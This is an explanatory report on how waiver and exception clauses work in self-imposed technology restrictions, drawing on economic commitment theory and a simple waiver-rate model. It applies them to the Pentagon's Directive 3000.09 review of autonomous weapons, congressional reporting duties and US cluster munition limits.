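# Waivers and exceptions in self-imposed technology restrictions, and what they imply for AI developers' commitments

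## What is a waiver clause, and why would anyone write one into a rule meant to bind them?

Governments and companies sometimes limit their own use or sale of a technology. A defence ministry may require a senior review before it fields a certain kind of weapon. A government may forbid its firms to export advanced chips, and an artificial intelligence (AI) developer may promise to hold back a model above some level of ability until it has particular safeguards in place. These restrictions are self-imposed, meaning that they can be lifted by the body they bind or by the government that set them for its own agencies and firms.

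Self-imposed restrictions on technology usually include a way to depart from them. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons allows its review to be waived for urgent military need. AI developers include several ways to depart from their safety frameworks, which are published policies that link a model's capabilities to required safeguards. These frameworks consist largely of conditional commitments of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y, or will not proceed".

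A waiver clause allows a named person or office to set a rule aside in a particular case while the rule stays in force. Economists and lawyers have found reasons to include one in a self-imposed rule, even though it looks self-defeating because whoever made the rule could have chosen not to make it at all. They have also found reasons to leave it out. Most of the disagreement is about how burdensome it is to use the waiver.

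### Five ways past a rule

The author of a rule can get past it in five ways without openly breaking it.

- A waiver is a decision by a named authority to set the rule aside in one case. Barron and Rakoff (2013), in *In Defense of Big Waiver*, give the example of US grain: nobody may export it without official inspection, but the Secretary of Agriculture may waive the inspection in an emergency.
- An exception (or exemption) is a class of cases that the rule's own text leaves out, with no decision needed each time. US bans on foreign aid, for instance, commonly leave room for emergency food and disaster relief, as Rennack (2003), in *China*, a report on sanctions for the US Congress, points out.
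- A licence is permission, usually granted on application, to do what an export control otherwise forbids. In 2003 a US firm needed one to ship most items on the Commerce Department's control list to China.
- Reinterpretation means reading a rule's terms more narrowly, so that a case no longer falls under it. A company that bans "military" sales and then classes a border-guard contract as policing has reinterpreted its ban.
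- Amendment changes the rule itself, after which nobody needs a waiver. Congress did this for the fiscal year 2002 when it took China off the list of countries barred from indirect US aid.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) advises federal agencies on procedure. Its *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) uses "waiver" when Congress has expressly authorised an agency to excuse someone, and "exemption" when that authority is only implicit.

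The five are worth distinguishing because they leave different evidence. A waiver normally leaves a named person's decision, and a licence leaves an application and an answer. An exception leaves nothing to count unless the rule also requires a report. Reinterpretation may leave only a memo or a changed habit. Anyone who searches only for waivers will miss rules that were loosened in other ways. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* surveys how states loosen their treaty obligations, and lists unilateral reinterpretation and plain noncompliance alongside formal escape clauses. Helfer adds that scholars have made much more progress on how the clauses are written than on what states do in practice.

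Non-enforcement resembles waiver but differs in law. As Barron and Rakoff explain, a waiver makes the conduct lawful for as long as it lasts, whereas an agency that declines to prosecute leaves the prohibition in force and can change its mind. A body that polices itself can also fail to apply its rule, which leaves no record.

### The five parts of a waiver clause

Waiver clauses vary a great deal, and most of the variation lies in five places.

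| Part | What it settles | A tight version | A loose version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger standard | What must be true before anyone may waive | "Essential to national security interests" | "National interest" |
| Waiver authority | Who may grant the waiver | One senior official, with no power to delegate | Any programme manager |
| Scope | How much of the rule lapses, and for whom | One requirement, for one system | The whole rule, for everyone |
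| Duration | When the waiver ends | A fixed date | No end date |
| Disclosure | Who learns of it, and when | Published reasons | No notice to anyone outside |

The two trigger standards in the table come from US sanctions law. Rennack calls "national interest" the easiest standard to meet and reports that many consider "essential to national security interests" the most rigorous. A vague trigger can loosen a rule as much as one that is easy to meet. Under the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, a country could devalue its currency in a "fundamental disequilibrium", a phrase that even economists could not define precisely. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) blame that vagueness for frequent devaluations and limited cooperation.

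Waiver authority matters most when the office that grants the waiver also wants the result. A government that judges its own excuse is seldom as strict as outside judges can be. Rangel, in *WTO General Exceptions*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, counts 48 attempts by governments to rely on the general exceptions in World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements, two of which succeeded.

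Barron and Rakoff distinguish "little waiver", a limited power to deal with unusual cases, from "big waiver", a power to set aside a statute's central requirements. They treat the two as ends of a continuum. In the most extreme form of big waiver, an agency could waive any part of a law without receiving an application or first establishing any particular fact. As far as they know, Congress has never granted a power that broad. It came close in the No Child Left Behind Act, a schools law of the early 2000s, and the Education Department used that power to begin replacing the law's central requirements.

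Short waivers and public disclosure tend to go together. ACUS advises agencies to announce how long each waiver lasts, even if that is "indefinitely", and to publish written explanations where they can. Helfer describes a study of states that suspended human rights obligations during emergencies between 1976 and 2007. Stable democracies with strong courts were the most likely to do so, and they generally stated which rights they had suspended and for how long. Where courts were weak or voters could not easily remove their leaders, governments that suspended rights generally did not give these details, and they kept the suspensions in place for years.

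### Why a promise that is best to make can be costly to keep

The theoretical case for binding oneself starts from a problem economists call time inconsistency, in which the best plan to announce today may not be the best plan to carry out tomorrow. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that this can happen even to a well-informed government whose goals never change. The background paper for their 2004 economics Nobel Prize gives tax rates and monetary policy instruments as examples of the choices involved.

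Their simplest example is a flood plain where society would prefer that nobody build. Once houses stand there, though, the government's best course is to pay for dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and the government ends up paying. A law against building on the plain would help, but a firm promise not to build dams does not, because everyone can see that the government will want to break it.

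The mathematics needs only two periods. Let the government choose policies π₁ and π₂, let the public make decisions x₁ and x₂, and let S measure how well society does. The public chooses x₁ partly on the basis of what it expects π₂ to be. By the second period x₁ lies in the past, so a government with a free hand picks π₂ to satisfy

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

The best plan made in advance has one more term on the left-hand side:

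(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

This term is the effect of the expected later policy on what people did earlier. A government that decides afresh in the second period leaves it out, and unless the term is zero, the outcome is worse than what the government could have achieved by binding itself. Kydland and Prescott stress that this happens even though each decision takes the whole future into account. Nothing makes the later policymaker weigh how expectations influenced the choices people have already made.

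A technology restriction can have the same structure. A company that promises to hold back a risky product may gain trust from customers, patience from regulators and perhaps some restraint from rivals. By the time the product is ready, the company has already had much of that benefit, and it mostly loses by delaying the release. If others foresee this, the promise gains the company little in the first place.

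### The case for a costly exit

A rule with no exceptions would be best if temptation were the only problem, but rules also have to work in circumstances nobody foresaw. Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, studied a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. The appointment makes low inflation credible, but such a banker responds too little to economic shocks. Lohmann's solution is for the government to keep the power to dismiss the banker but face a penalty for using it. In ordinary times the penalty outweighs the benefit of dismissal, so the banker sets policy without interference. In an extreme shock it would not, and the banker, knowing this, adjusts policy just enough to keep the job.

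In Lohmann's model, the government never uses its escape clause, but having one still changes policy. A record with no waivers could therefore mean either that the rule held or that the reviewer softened each decision to avoid being overruled.

*Why Do Institutions Matter?* (Lohmann 2003) examines what deters policymakers from abandoning their own commitments. Governments can abolish central banks and exchange-rate pegs by decree, just as they created them, so only the political consequences of doing so keep them in place. Lohmann uses the term "audience cost" for the punishment that voters, markets or other governments inflict on a policymaker who defects. Audiences differ in what they notice and forgive. A mass electorate can throw a government out over a devaluation, but it will not follow a technical justification. A small expert audience can tell a good excuse from a bad one, though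 it may lack the power to punish. Germany's Bundesbank announced a monetary target every year from 1973 and regularly missed it. Each time it explained itself to specialists who followed monetary policy, and its reputation did not suffer. Lohmann argues that the punishment should ideally be light enough that defecting is sometimes worthwhile, but severe enough that it isn't always.

Rosendorff and Milner reach a similar result for trade. In their model, two countries agree to keep tariffs low, but each faces unpredictable domestic pressure for protection in every period. Without an escape clause, a severe enough surge in that pressure makes one country defect, and cooperation ends. With a clause, that country can raise its tariffs temporarily, pay a penalty agreed beforehand, and return to the agreement. The penalty must be low enough that a country under severe pressure uses the clause instead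 of defecting, but high enough that countries don't use it constantly, which would leave the agreement achieving little.

The trade record fits the claim that exits are used more when the penalty for using them is smaller. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that invoked the main escape clause, Article XIX, owed compensation to the exporters it hurt or faced retaliation from them. Governments invoked it 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the antidumping clause, which had no such requirement, more than two thousand times from 1970 on. Part of the gap may have other causes, since the two clauses also differ in what a government has to prove. Helfer also reports research by Krzysztof Pelc which found that compensation and retaliation under Article XIX dwindled to a trivial role while the total number of uses kept growing. Instead, a country had to show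 that its circumstances met the stated criteria, and other members could challenge it. That check is weaker when the facts are private. Bagwell and Staiger (2004) model this problem in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, where only the government itself knows how much pressure it is under.

Another argument for a waiver clause is that the rule might not be adopted without one. In *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) observe that stronger commitments are more damaging to break, which is a key reason policymakers avoid them. Barron and Rakoff defend big waiver on similar grounds. They argue that Congress will enact a demanding policy it would otherwise reject, because it knows that someone can adjust the policy later.

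### The case for rules without exits

Kydland and Prescott favoured rules over discretion. In their inflation example, unemployment falls below its natural rate only if prices rise faster than people expected. People learn to expect the government to try this, so the economy settles at high inflation with unemployment no lower. A government with no discretion would have done better. An escape clause restores some of that discretion, and so some of the temptation to inflate.

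Obstfeld (1991) makes the sharpest version of the objection in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*. He accepts that a well-designed clause can improve on a rigid rule, but doubts that anyone can rely on getting that result. Suppose a government has pegged its currency and will face a fixed political penalty if it devalues. If workers expect the peg to hold, they ask for modest wages, unemployment stays low and the government rarely needs to devalue. If they expect a devaluation, they ask for higher wages, which destroy jobs and make devaluing worth the penalty. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling under the same clause and the same penalty.

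In one of Obstfeld's numerical examples, the government devalues in 13.5% of periods in the good case and 44.6% in the bad one. He measures the harm by how much larger the economy's shocks would have to be, under perfect commitment, to be as damaging. On that measure, where lower is better, the good case scores 1.90, a permanently fixed rate 2.16 and the bad case 2.65. A government that could not tell which case it would get might sensibly choose the fixed rate. With other numbers, where the temptation to devalue is weaker and the government is less inclined to give in, only one outcome is possible, and the clause does better than both a permanently fixed rate and full discretion.

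The European Exchange Rate Mechanism, a system of pegged but adjustable currencies, shows how hard it is to settle the matter from cases. Its members became less tolerant of adjustments as monetary union approached, and Britain and Italy left in 1992. Rosendorff and Milner interpret this as the result of the system becoming too rigid. Obstfeld's 1991 argument that defending a peg becomes too expensive once enough people expect an exit explains the same events about as well.

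Barron and Rakoff concede that a waiver clause also makes it easy for legislators to take credit for strict rules they are confident will never take effect. Some drafters avoid this problem by allowing only complete withdrawal. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces and most of the SALT agreements on strategic weapons had no clause for temporary suspension, though some let a party leave after giving notice. Rosendorff and Milner explain this by arguing that arms control exposes leaders to fewer sudden shocks at home than trade does.

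Both sides of this debate assume that someone other than the party using a waiver helps set the penalty for using it. Trading partners bargain over the penalty, and in Obstfeld's model society imposes it on the official. A body that restricts itself usually drafts its own clause and can make the penalty as small as it likes. Any real penalty then has to come from outsiders, who can punish or excuse a waiver only if they hear about it, so disclosure matters more in a self-imposed restriction than in a treaty.

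### A worked model

A simple model shows how much the burden of invoking a waiver affects how often it is used. Suppose a body repeatedly wants to do something its rule would block. Each time, keeping the rule imposes a burden k, such as a delay, a lost sale or a military risk. Waiving it imposes a burden c, such as paperwork, explanations or damage to someone's standing. The body waives the rule whenever k is greater than c. If k is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 100, the waiver rate, meaning the share of these occasions on which the body grants a waiver, is (100 − c)/100.

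| Cost of the exit (c) | Waiver rate | Expected waivers in ten occasions | Chance of no waiver in ten occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 80 | 20% | 2 | 11% |
| 50 | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 80% | 8 | about 1 in 10 million |

Even if the burden of using a waiver is set at 80 out of a possible 100, someone will probably use it before long. With a 20% chance of a waiver on each occasion, the chance of getting through ten occasions without one is 0.8^10, or about 11%. A strict clause should therefore still produce some waivers, and a single one is poor evidence that the rule has eroded.

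A waiver clause can keep a rule in force. With the same numbers, suppose the body would scrap the rule on any occasion when the burden of keeping it exceeded 90. Without a waiver clause, the rule has a 35% chance of lasting ten occasions. If using the waiver carries a burden of 80, the body waives the rule about twice in ten occasions and never has reason to scrap it. A waiver with a burden above 90 would not help, because scrapping the rule would be less burdensome.

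The model leaves out several things that matter. It treats occasions as independent, but a war or a commercial race can raise k for months, so waivers come in clusters with long gaps between them. It takes k as given, while in Obstfeld's argument the expectation of a waiver can itself raise k. It also holds c constant, though the tenth waiver may embarrass an official much less than the first.

### How to tell whether an exception has become routine

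A count of waivers is hard to interpret without knowing how many times a waiver could have been used. A rule waived on twenty of twenty-five occasions is very different from one waived on twenty of two thousand. The count of 150 uses of Article XIX has this problem, because nobody knows how often governments qualified for the clause but didn't use it. Public Citizen's figure of two successes in 48 attempts at least has a denominator. Economists have treated credibility in a similar way. In *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003) give a central bank a constant, publicly known probability of breaking its promise, and vary that probability to cover the range from full commitment to none.

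A count of zero waivers needs the same care. If the true waiver rate is 20%, three occasions will pass without a waiver about half the time. It takes fourteen occasions for the chance of seeing no waivers to fall below 5%. Many technology restrictions have had fewer than fourteen occasions for a waiver, or have had them in secret.

The denominator of a waiver rate is also easy to get wrong. It is usually the number of applications, which leaves out everyone who expected a refusal and never applied, so the rate looks higher than it is. Reinterpreting the rule makes the rate look lower, because cases that would have needed a waiver no longer fall under the rule and aren't counted. Where a body doesn't have to disclose its waivers, the published number is only a minimum.

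Four signs help show that an exception has become routine, and the first is the waiver rate. There is no natural cut-off, but once a body waives its rule more than half the time, permission has become the normal result. Good data on waiver rates are rare, so the other three signs are useful too.

Repeated renewal of a waiver is easier to observe. US law barred indirect aid to China from fiscal year 1993, and the President waived the bar every year until Congress dropped it. Rennack judges that the prohibition had little effect. Each waiver was a separate decision under a valid clause, but together they amounted to a standing policy of not applying the rule.

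Another sign is that lower-ranking officials start approving waivers. This lowers c in the model, because a minister's signature takes more time and carries more political risk than a desk officer's. Delegation can have innocent causes, such as a growing caseload, but an observer can still infer from it that the organisation no longer regards the decision as exceptional.

The last sign, which can be read either way, is that a rule's author later rewrites it to match practice, as Congress did for China in 2002. ACUS recommends that an agency that has approved many similar waivers consider revising the regulation, which is sensible when the rule is outdated. But a rewrite also brings the waiver rate down to zero, because nothing is left to waive, so the figures look best just after the restriction is removed. To tell whether the rewrite updated the restriction or abandoned it, one has to compare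 the two texts and see whether the new one still stops the cases that prompted the old one.

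## Has the Pentagon ever waived its review of autonomous weapons?

No waiver of the US Defense Department's review of autonomous weapons is publicly known, but the department has not ruled one out. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the review. Since 2023 officials have refused to discuss which weapons go through it. Congress has required notice of every waiver since December 2025, but the notices go to its defence committees and none appears to be public.

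The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires certain weapons to pass a review by senior officials before the department develops or fields them. Ashton Carter issued it as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) when he was Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking official. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, signed the revised version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The directive does not ban any weapons. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office led the revision, made that point to reporters on the day the new version was released and called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

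### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The system still counts as autonomous if a person is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has picked. A specific group is a particular set of targets, such as one flotilla of enemy ships, rather than a type of target, such as a model of tank.

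Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on how the military intends to use it as well as on its design. A homing missile that locks on after launch is semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the targets they chose. The same missile is autonomous if the crew fires it into an area to find any tank of a given model. A programme office can therefore sometimes avoid the review by describing a weapon's intended use more narrowly.

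The directive excludes some things, including cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion matters more than it used to, because software that analyses data and suggests targets to a human doesn't obviously count as a weapon system, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes such tools as helping troops identify likely targets in the war in Iran.

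### Who reviews what

A weapon that needs the review must pass it twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must also approve it before formal development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment must approve it before fielding.

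At the earlier review, these officials check the design and the plans. The weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It must finish an attack within the time and area its operators intended; if it can't, it must break off or request further input. It also needs a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the officials check whether tests covered realistic conditions, operators have adequate training, and engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it behaves unexpectedly.

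In a major programme, formal development starts fairly late, at a decision point called Milestone B, so laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments need no senior approval. An approval can also cover later versions of a weapon, unless changes to its algorithms, missions, targets or operating conditions take it outside what the officials approved.

The 2023 version excepts the following from the review:

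- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment and not people;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, with the same limit on targets;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of electronic attack.

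Suppose the Army wants an armed patrol robot. If a soldier picks every target, the robot is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If it can also select and fire on vehicles that attack it, under a soldier's supervision, it still needs no senior review under the 2023 text. If it also has a mode in which it roams an area and attacks any enemy vehicle it finds, the whole system needs both reviews, including the modes that would have been exempt on their own.

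Under the 2012 text, the robot would have needed the review as soon as it could choose targets in its own defence, because the exception for local defence covered only crewed platforms and installations. Hicks's revision added uncrewed ones, and extended the exception to networked defences where the weapon is away from the base it protects. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that in the new exception "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work", since almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could be said to defend it. He also pointed out that a tank counts as equipment even though it has people inside.

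These amendments reduced the number of cases in which a waiver would be needed. The revision also made the review easier to use by adding a flowchart and a working group that advises programme offices on whether they need approval. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said the old directive had left it unclear whom to approach or how to begin. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was more critical, saying the directive is "not a policy of self-restraint" because it helps the US develop these weapons within existing law.

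### What the Deputy Secretary can waive

The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review in both versions, but the terms became looser in 2023.

| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger standard | "Urgent military operational need" | "Urgent military need" |
| Who requests it | Two under secretaries and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Any one of three under secretaries or the Vice Chairman |
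| Who grants it | Deputy Secretary | Deputy Secretary |
| Legal review | Expressly outside the waiver | Absent from the waiver clause, but required by another paragraph |
| Time limit | None | None |
| Notice outside the department | None | None in the directive; a later law requires notice to Congress |

Only the Deputy Secretary of Defense can grant a waiver, but the directive sets few other limits. It does not define "urgent", set an end date, or require written reasons. The most important change may be from "and" to "or" in the list of people who can request a waiver. The 2012 wording suggested that all three reviewers had to make the request jointly. Under the 2023 wording, a single reviewer can ask the Deputy Secretary to bypass the other two.

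The 2023 waiver covers only the paragraph of the directive that requires the senior approvals and the section that sets out what the reviewers check. Everything else stays in force. The services must still design weapons to allow appropriate human judgment and test them rigorously and realistically. Anyone who uses the weapons must still follow the law of war. Lawyers must also still review each weapon that the services and defence agencies acquire or modify, because a separate paragraph requires it, but senior officials would no longer have to confirm that the legal review had taken place.

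A waiver therefore keeps the standards in force but removes the senior review of whether a weapon meets them. The military service that wants the weapon would largely decide for itself whether the design allowed enough human judgment. Some outside scrutiny would remain, because the Pentagon's operational testing office evaluates the systems under its oversight even when the senior review is waived.

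The requirement for "appropriate" human judgment also leaves room for interpretation. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same system. An official who thinks a weapon allows too little human judgment for one purpose may therefore find it allows enough for another, without issuing a waiver.

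### What officials have said

The clearest statement came in March 2019, when the Pentagon told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been "required to undergo" the senior review. The directive had been in force for more than six years by then.

The department stopped giving such answers around the time of the revision. On 30 January 2023, five days after the new directive took effect, officials briefed groups affiliated with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Wareham said the groups asked how the department had used the review, and the officials replied that they could not comment on specific weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reported similar refusals through the summer and autumn. When DefenseScoop asked whether the department had assessed any autonomous system at all, a spokesperson had nothing to add.

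In August 2023 a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy went a little further, telling DefenseScoop, "We have started that process", and adding that the details were classified. This may mean that a weapon had entered review, or only that the new working group had begun its work, though the official also said that the department was putting the directive's rigour into practice. In June 2026 DefenseScoop still described the Pentagon as largely unforthcoming about how it applied the directive.

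None of these statements mentions waivers. The 2019 answer concerned reviews, and the later refusals covered the whole process.

### Why there might have been no reviews

Breaking Defense offered two explanations for the 2019 statement. Either no proposed weapon had the combination of features that triggers the review, or the department had waived the review for those that did. A third possibility is that autonomous weapons existed but were exempt from review under the rule's exceptions.

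The exceptions clearly cover some of the best-known autonomous weapons. The Navy's Aegis air-defence system and the Army's Patriot missiles have modes in which the computer selects targets and fires on its own, for use when threats arrive too fast for a human to handle. Hicks named Aegis destroyers and the Phalanx gun as examples of autonomy the department had used for decades. The US has long had autonomous weapons by the directive's definition, but these are exempt from the senior review because their role is defensive.

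Few other weapons were close to needing the review in 2019. Even in 2023, according to Breaking Defense, the most advanced autonomous programmes were still experimental. They included the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones meant to fly with crewed fighters, and the Navy's Sea Hunter ship. The review starts only at formal development, so a programme could experiment for years before needing one.

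The review may also have discouraged some designs. If Scharre is right that nobody knew how to start the old process, programme managers had a good reason to avoid it by keeping an operator in charge of choosing targets. The review would then have changed behaviour without being used, as Lohmann argues escape clauses can. No public evidence shows how often this happened, and outsiders cannot tell whether an unused review deterred people or simply never applied.

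Secret waivers are the least likely explanation for the period up to 2019, although they fit the literal wording of the 2019 statement, because a weapon whose review the Deputy Secretary had waived would not have been "required to undergo" it. A waiver only makes sense for a weapon that fits no exception and is about to enter formal development or service, and no such weapon is publicly known from before 2019. The other explanations don't require a secret decision. If they are right, the Pentagon issued no waivers because it had no occasion to, and the lack of waivers up to 2019 is no evidence that it would resist using one under pressure.

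That reasoning is weaker for the years after 2023. That year Hicks launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. She said that its systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, but a programme that large makes it more likely that some design will need approval and that someone will be in a hurry to get it. If the unnamed official's remark did refer to a weapon under review, the department stopped answering questions at about the time it began to face cases in which it might want a waiver.

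In one well-known case, the US government kept a waiver of its own rules on force secret. In 2013 President Obama adopted rules for strikes outside active war zones, including a requirement that targets pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans. In April 2015 Adam Entous of the Wall Street Journal, citing current and former officials, reported that Obama had secretly exempted the CIA's drone strikes in Pakistan from that requirement. The report followed the disclosure that a CIA strike in January had killed two hostages, an American and an Italian. For nearly two years, anyone who relied on the announced rules would have thought them stricter than they were in Pakistan, where the CIA's campaign had been heaviest.

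The comparison is limited because covert strikes involve a small circle of officials, while a new weapon normally involves contractors, testers and budget documents, which make it harder to hide. But the case shows that an American administration can announce a restriction on force, then waive part of it for a whole campaign without saying so, and that the public may learn of the waiver only through a leak.

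Officials can also fail to follow a rule without waiving it. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon weapons and other projects with AI capabilities don't always closely follow the department's AI guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Those guidelines are broader than the senior review, so the finding doesn't show that any weapon skipped the review, but it does make a lack of known waivers weaker evidence of compliance.

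### What the Pentagon now has to tell Congress

Congress has tried to fill the gap through the annual defence acts, adding a reporting duty in each of three successive years.

The act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, describing the change and the reasons for it. The act for 2025 adds a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The US Congress's *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, section 1061 of the act for 2026, imposes the most specific duty. The Secretary must notify the same committees in writing within 30 days after any waiver is issued. The notice must explain the rationale, describe the weapon or technology and state how long the waiver should last. Section 1061 also adds legal reviews to the yearly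 report.

Section 1061 fixes two of the weaknesses in the waiver clause by requiring the department to write down a reason for a waiver and state its expected duration, though the directive still sets no limit. The law also applies to "any successor directive", so the department can't avoid these requirements by reissuing the directive under another number.

The public may still not learn of a waiver. Notices must be unclassified, but the Secretary can put details in a classified annex, and section 1061 does not require anyone to publish even the unclassified part. The Congressional Research Service's primer, updated in March 2026, lists all three duties but mentions no notice or report that the Pentagon had submitted under them. That is weak evidence that there had been no waivers, since a public primer would not necessarily mention a notice sent to the committees.

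Section 1061 also covers only waivers. If a programme office decides that its weapon fits an exception, the 2023 directive calls for a written record of that decision before development and again before fielding. That record stays inside the department unless the yearly report covers it. The same is true of a decision to classify a weapon as semi-autonomous. Congress will learn of a formal waiver within a month, but it may not learn that an official has interpreted an exception broadly, which has much the same effect and doesn't need the Deputy Secretary's signature.

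### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order is in section 3(a) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets AI policy for the military and intelligence agencies. The order mentions neither the senior review nor the waiver. It requires the update to be consistent with the memorandum's general policy, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also calls for rigorous testing and systems that people can control. An official could cite that policy to justify either cutting back the review or keeping it. The memorandum is stricter about waivers of its own rules for AI vendors, which can last no more than a year.

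*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the yearly revision as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. That is slightly too strong, because Horowitz explained in 2023 that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. But moving from ten years to one is a large change. Officials now have a yearly chance to change a requirement that gets in the way, so they have less need to waive it. Faster revision may also be sensible, since AI capabilities in 2026 are far beyond those of 2023.

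Which weapons get reviewed depends largely on the directive's definitions. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating them rather than starting again. CSIS wants a broader change that would treat the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. This could bring targeting software under the directive for the first time. A new definition could just as easily narrow the review by classing more weapons as semi-autonomous.

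Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, worried that the department would rush. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June 2026, he asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians, and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory. His six numbered questions did not cover how often the department had used the waiver or the exceptions. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reported that he wanted answers by 26 June. He had received none when NOTUS spoke to him that month.

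Horowitz was less concerned, telling NOTUS that he trusted the military to want weapons that work reliably. A Defense Department official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text does not require that. It defines a class of weapons that choose their own targets without further human input, and sets out how officials may approve them. Anyone relying on the official's description would expect such weapons to need a waiver, even though the directive already allows them.

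The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether the department issued a new version by then, and so whether the senior review or the waiver has changed. If it did issue one, the law required the Secretary to tell the defence committees within 30 days what had changed and why, but not to announce it publicly. Meanwhile, the pressure to field these weapons has grown. In September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that planners aim for the command to begin operating by October 2027.

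Some senators want to prevent the department from changing or waiving the review on its own. On 8 June Chris Coons and Jack Reed, both Democrats, introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. Two days later the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence act for fiscal year 2027 that largely followed their text. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would write the existing review process into law, specify what human supervision involves and create a record of failures and near misses. It would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. Congress became interested partly because of a dispute earlier in the year between the Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic over limits on the use of Anthropic's models.

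Writing the review into law would change who can loosen it. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review in individual cases, and a Deputy Secretary has also signed each version of the directive that sets it out. If the review were required by statute, the department would need Congress to amend it and could waive it only as far as the law allowed. The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, would leave much more to the Pentagon, requiring it to update the directive and consider many of the same issues. Liang judged it uncertain whether the Senate provisions would get through the full Congress, and it is not clear whether they have survived.

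## What did exceptions do to US limits on cluster munitions and landmines?

The public record on US limits on cluster munitions and landmines is much fuller than the one on the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons. Officials loosened most of these limits by rewriting them. They used a waiver mainly to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, citing it twelve times between July 2023 and December 2024. Field commanders can now approve the use of either weapon, though they could already approve cluster munitions before the rules changed.

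### A 1% limit with a ten-year deadline

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or missile that opens in mid-air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosives, called submunitions, over an area. Armies value it because one round can hit many targets. Some submunitions fail to explode when they land and can kill people who come across them decades later. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024) cites a Red Cross estimate that 9 million to 27 million unexploded submunitions remained in Laos after the fighting of the 1960s and 1970s, causing more than 10,000 civilian casualties.

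In June 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates signed a policy meant to reduce this danger. Under the policy, US forces would be allowed to use a cluster munition after 2018 only if it left less than 1% of its submunitions unexploded. The Congressional Research Service calls this requirement "unwaiverable". It also applied to sales and transfers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Cluster Use Alleged; U.S. Clarifies Policy*. Until the end of 2018, any use of a less reliable munition needed approval from a combatant commander, a senior officer who runs US military operations across a region and answers to the Secretary of Defense.

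The standard was demanding. Some manufacturers claimed failure rates of 2% to 5%, while mine-clearance specialists often reported 10% to 30%. In the first three weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US and British forces scattered an estimated 1.8 million to 2 million submunitions. A failure rate of 1% would have left about 20,000 of them unexploded, compared with 180,000 to 600,000 at a rate of 10% to 30%.

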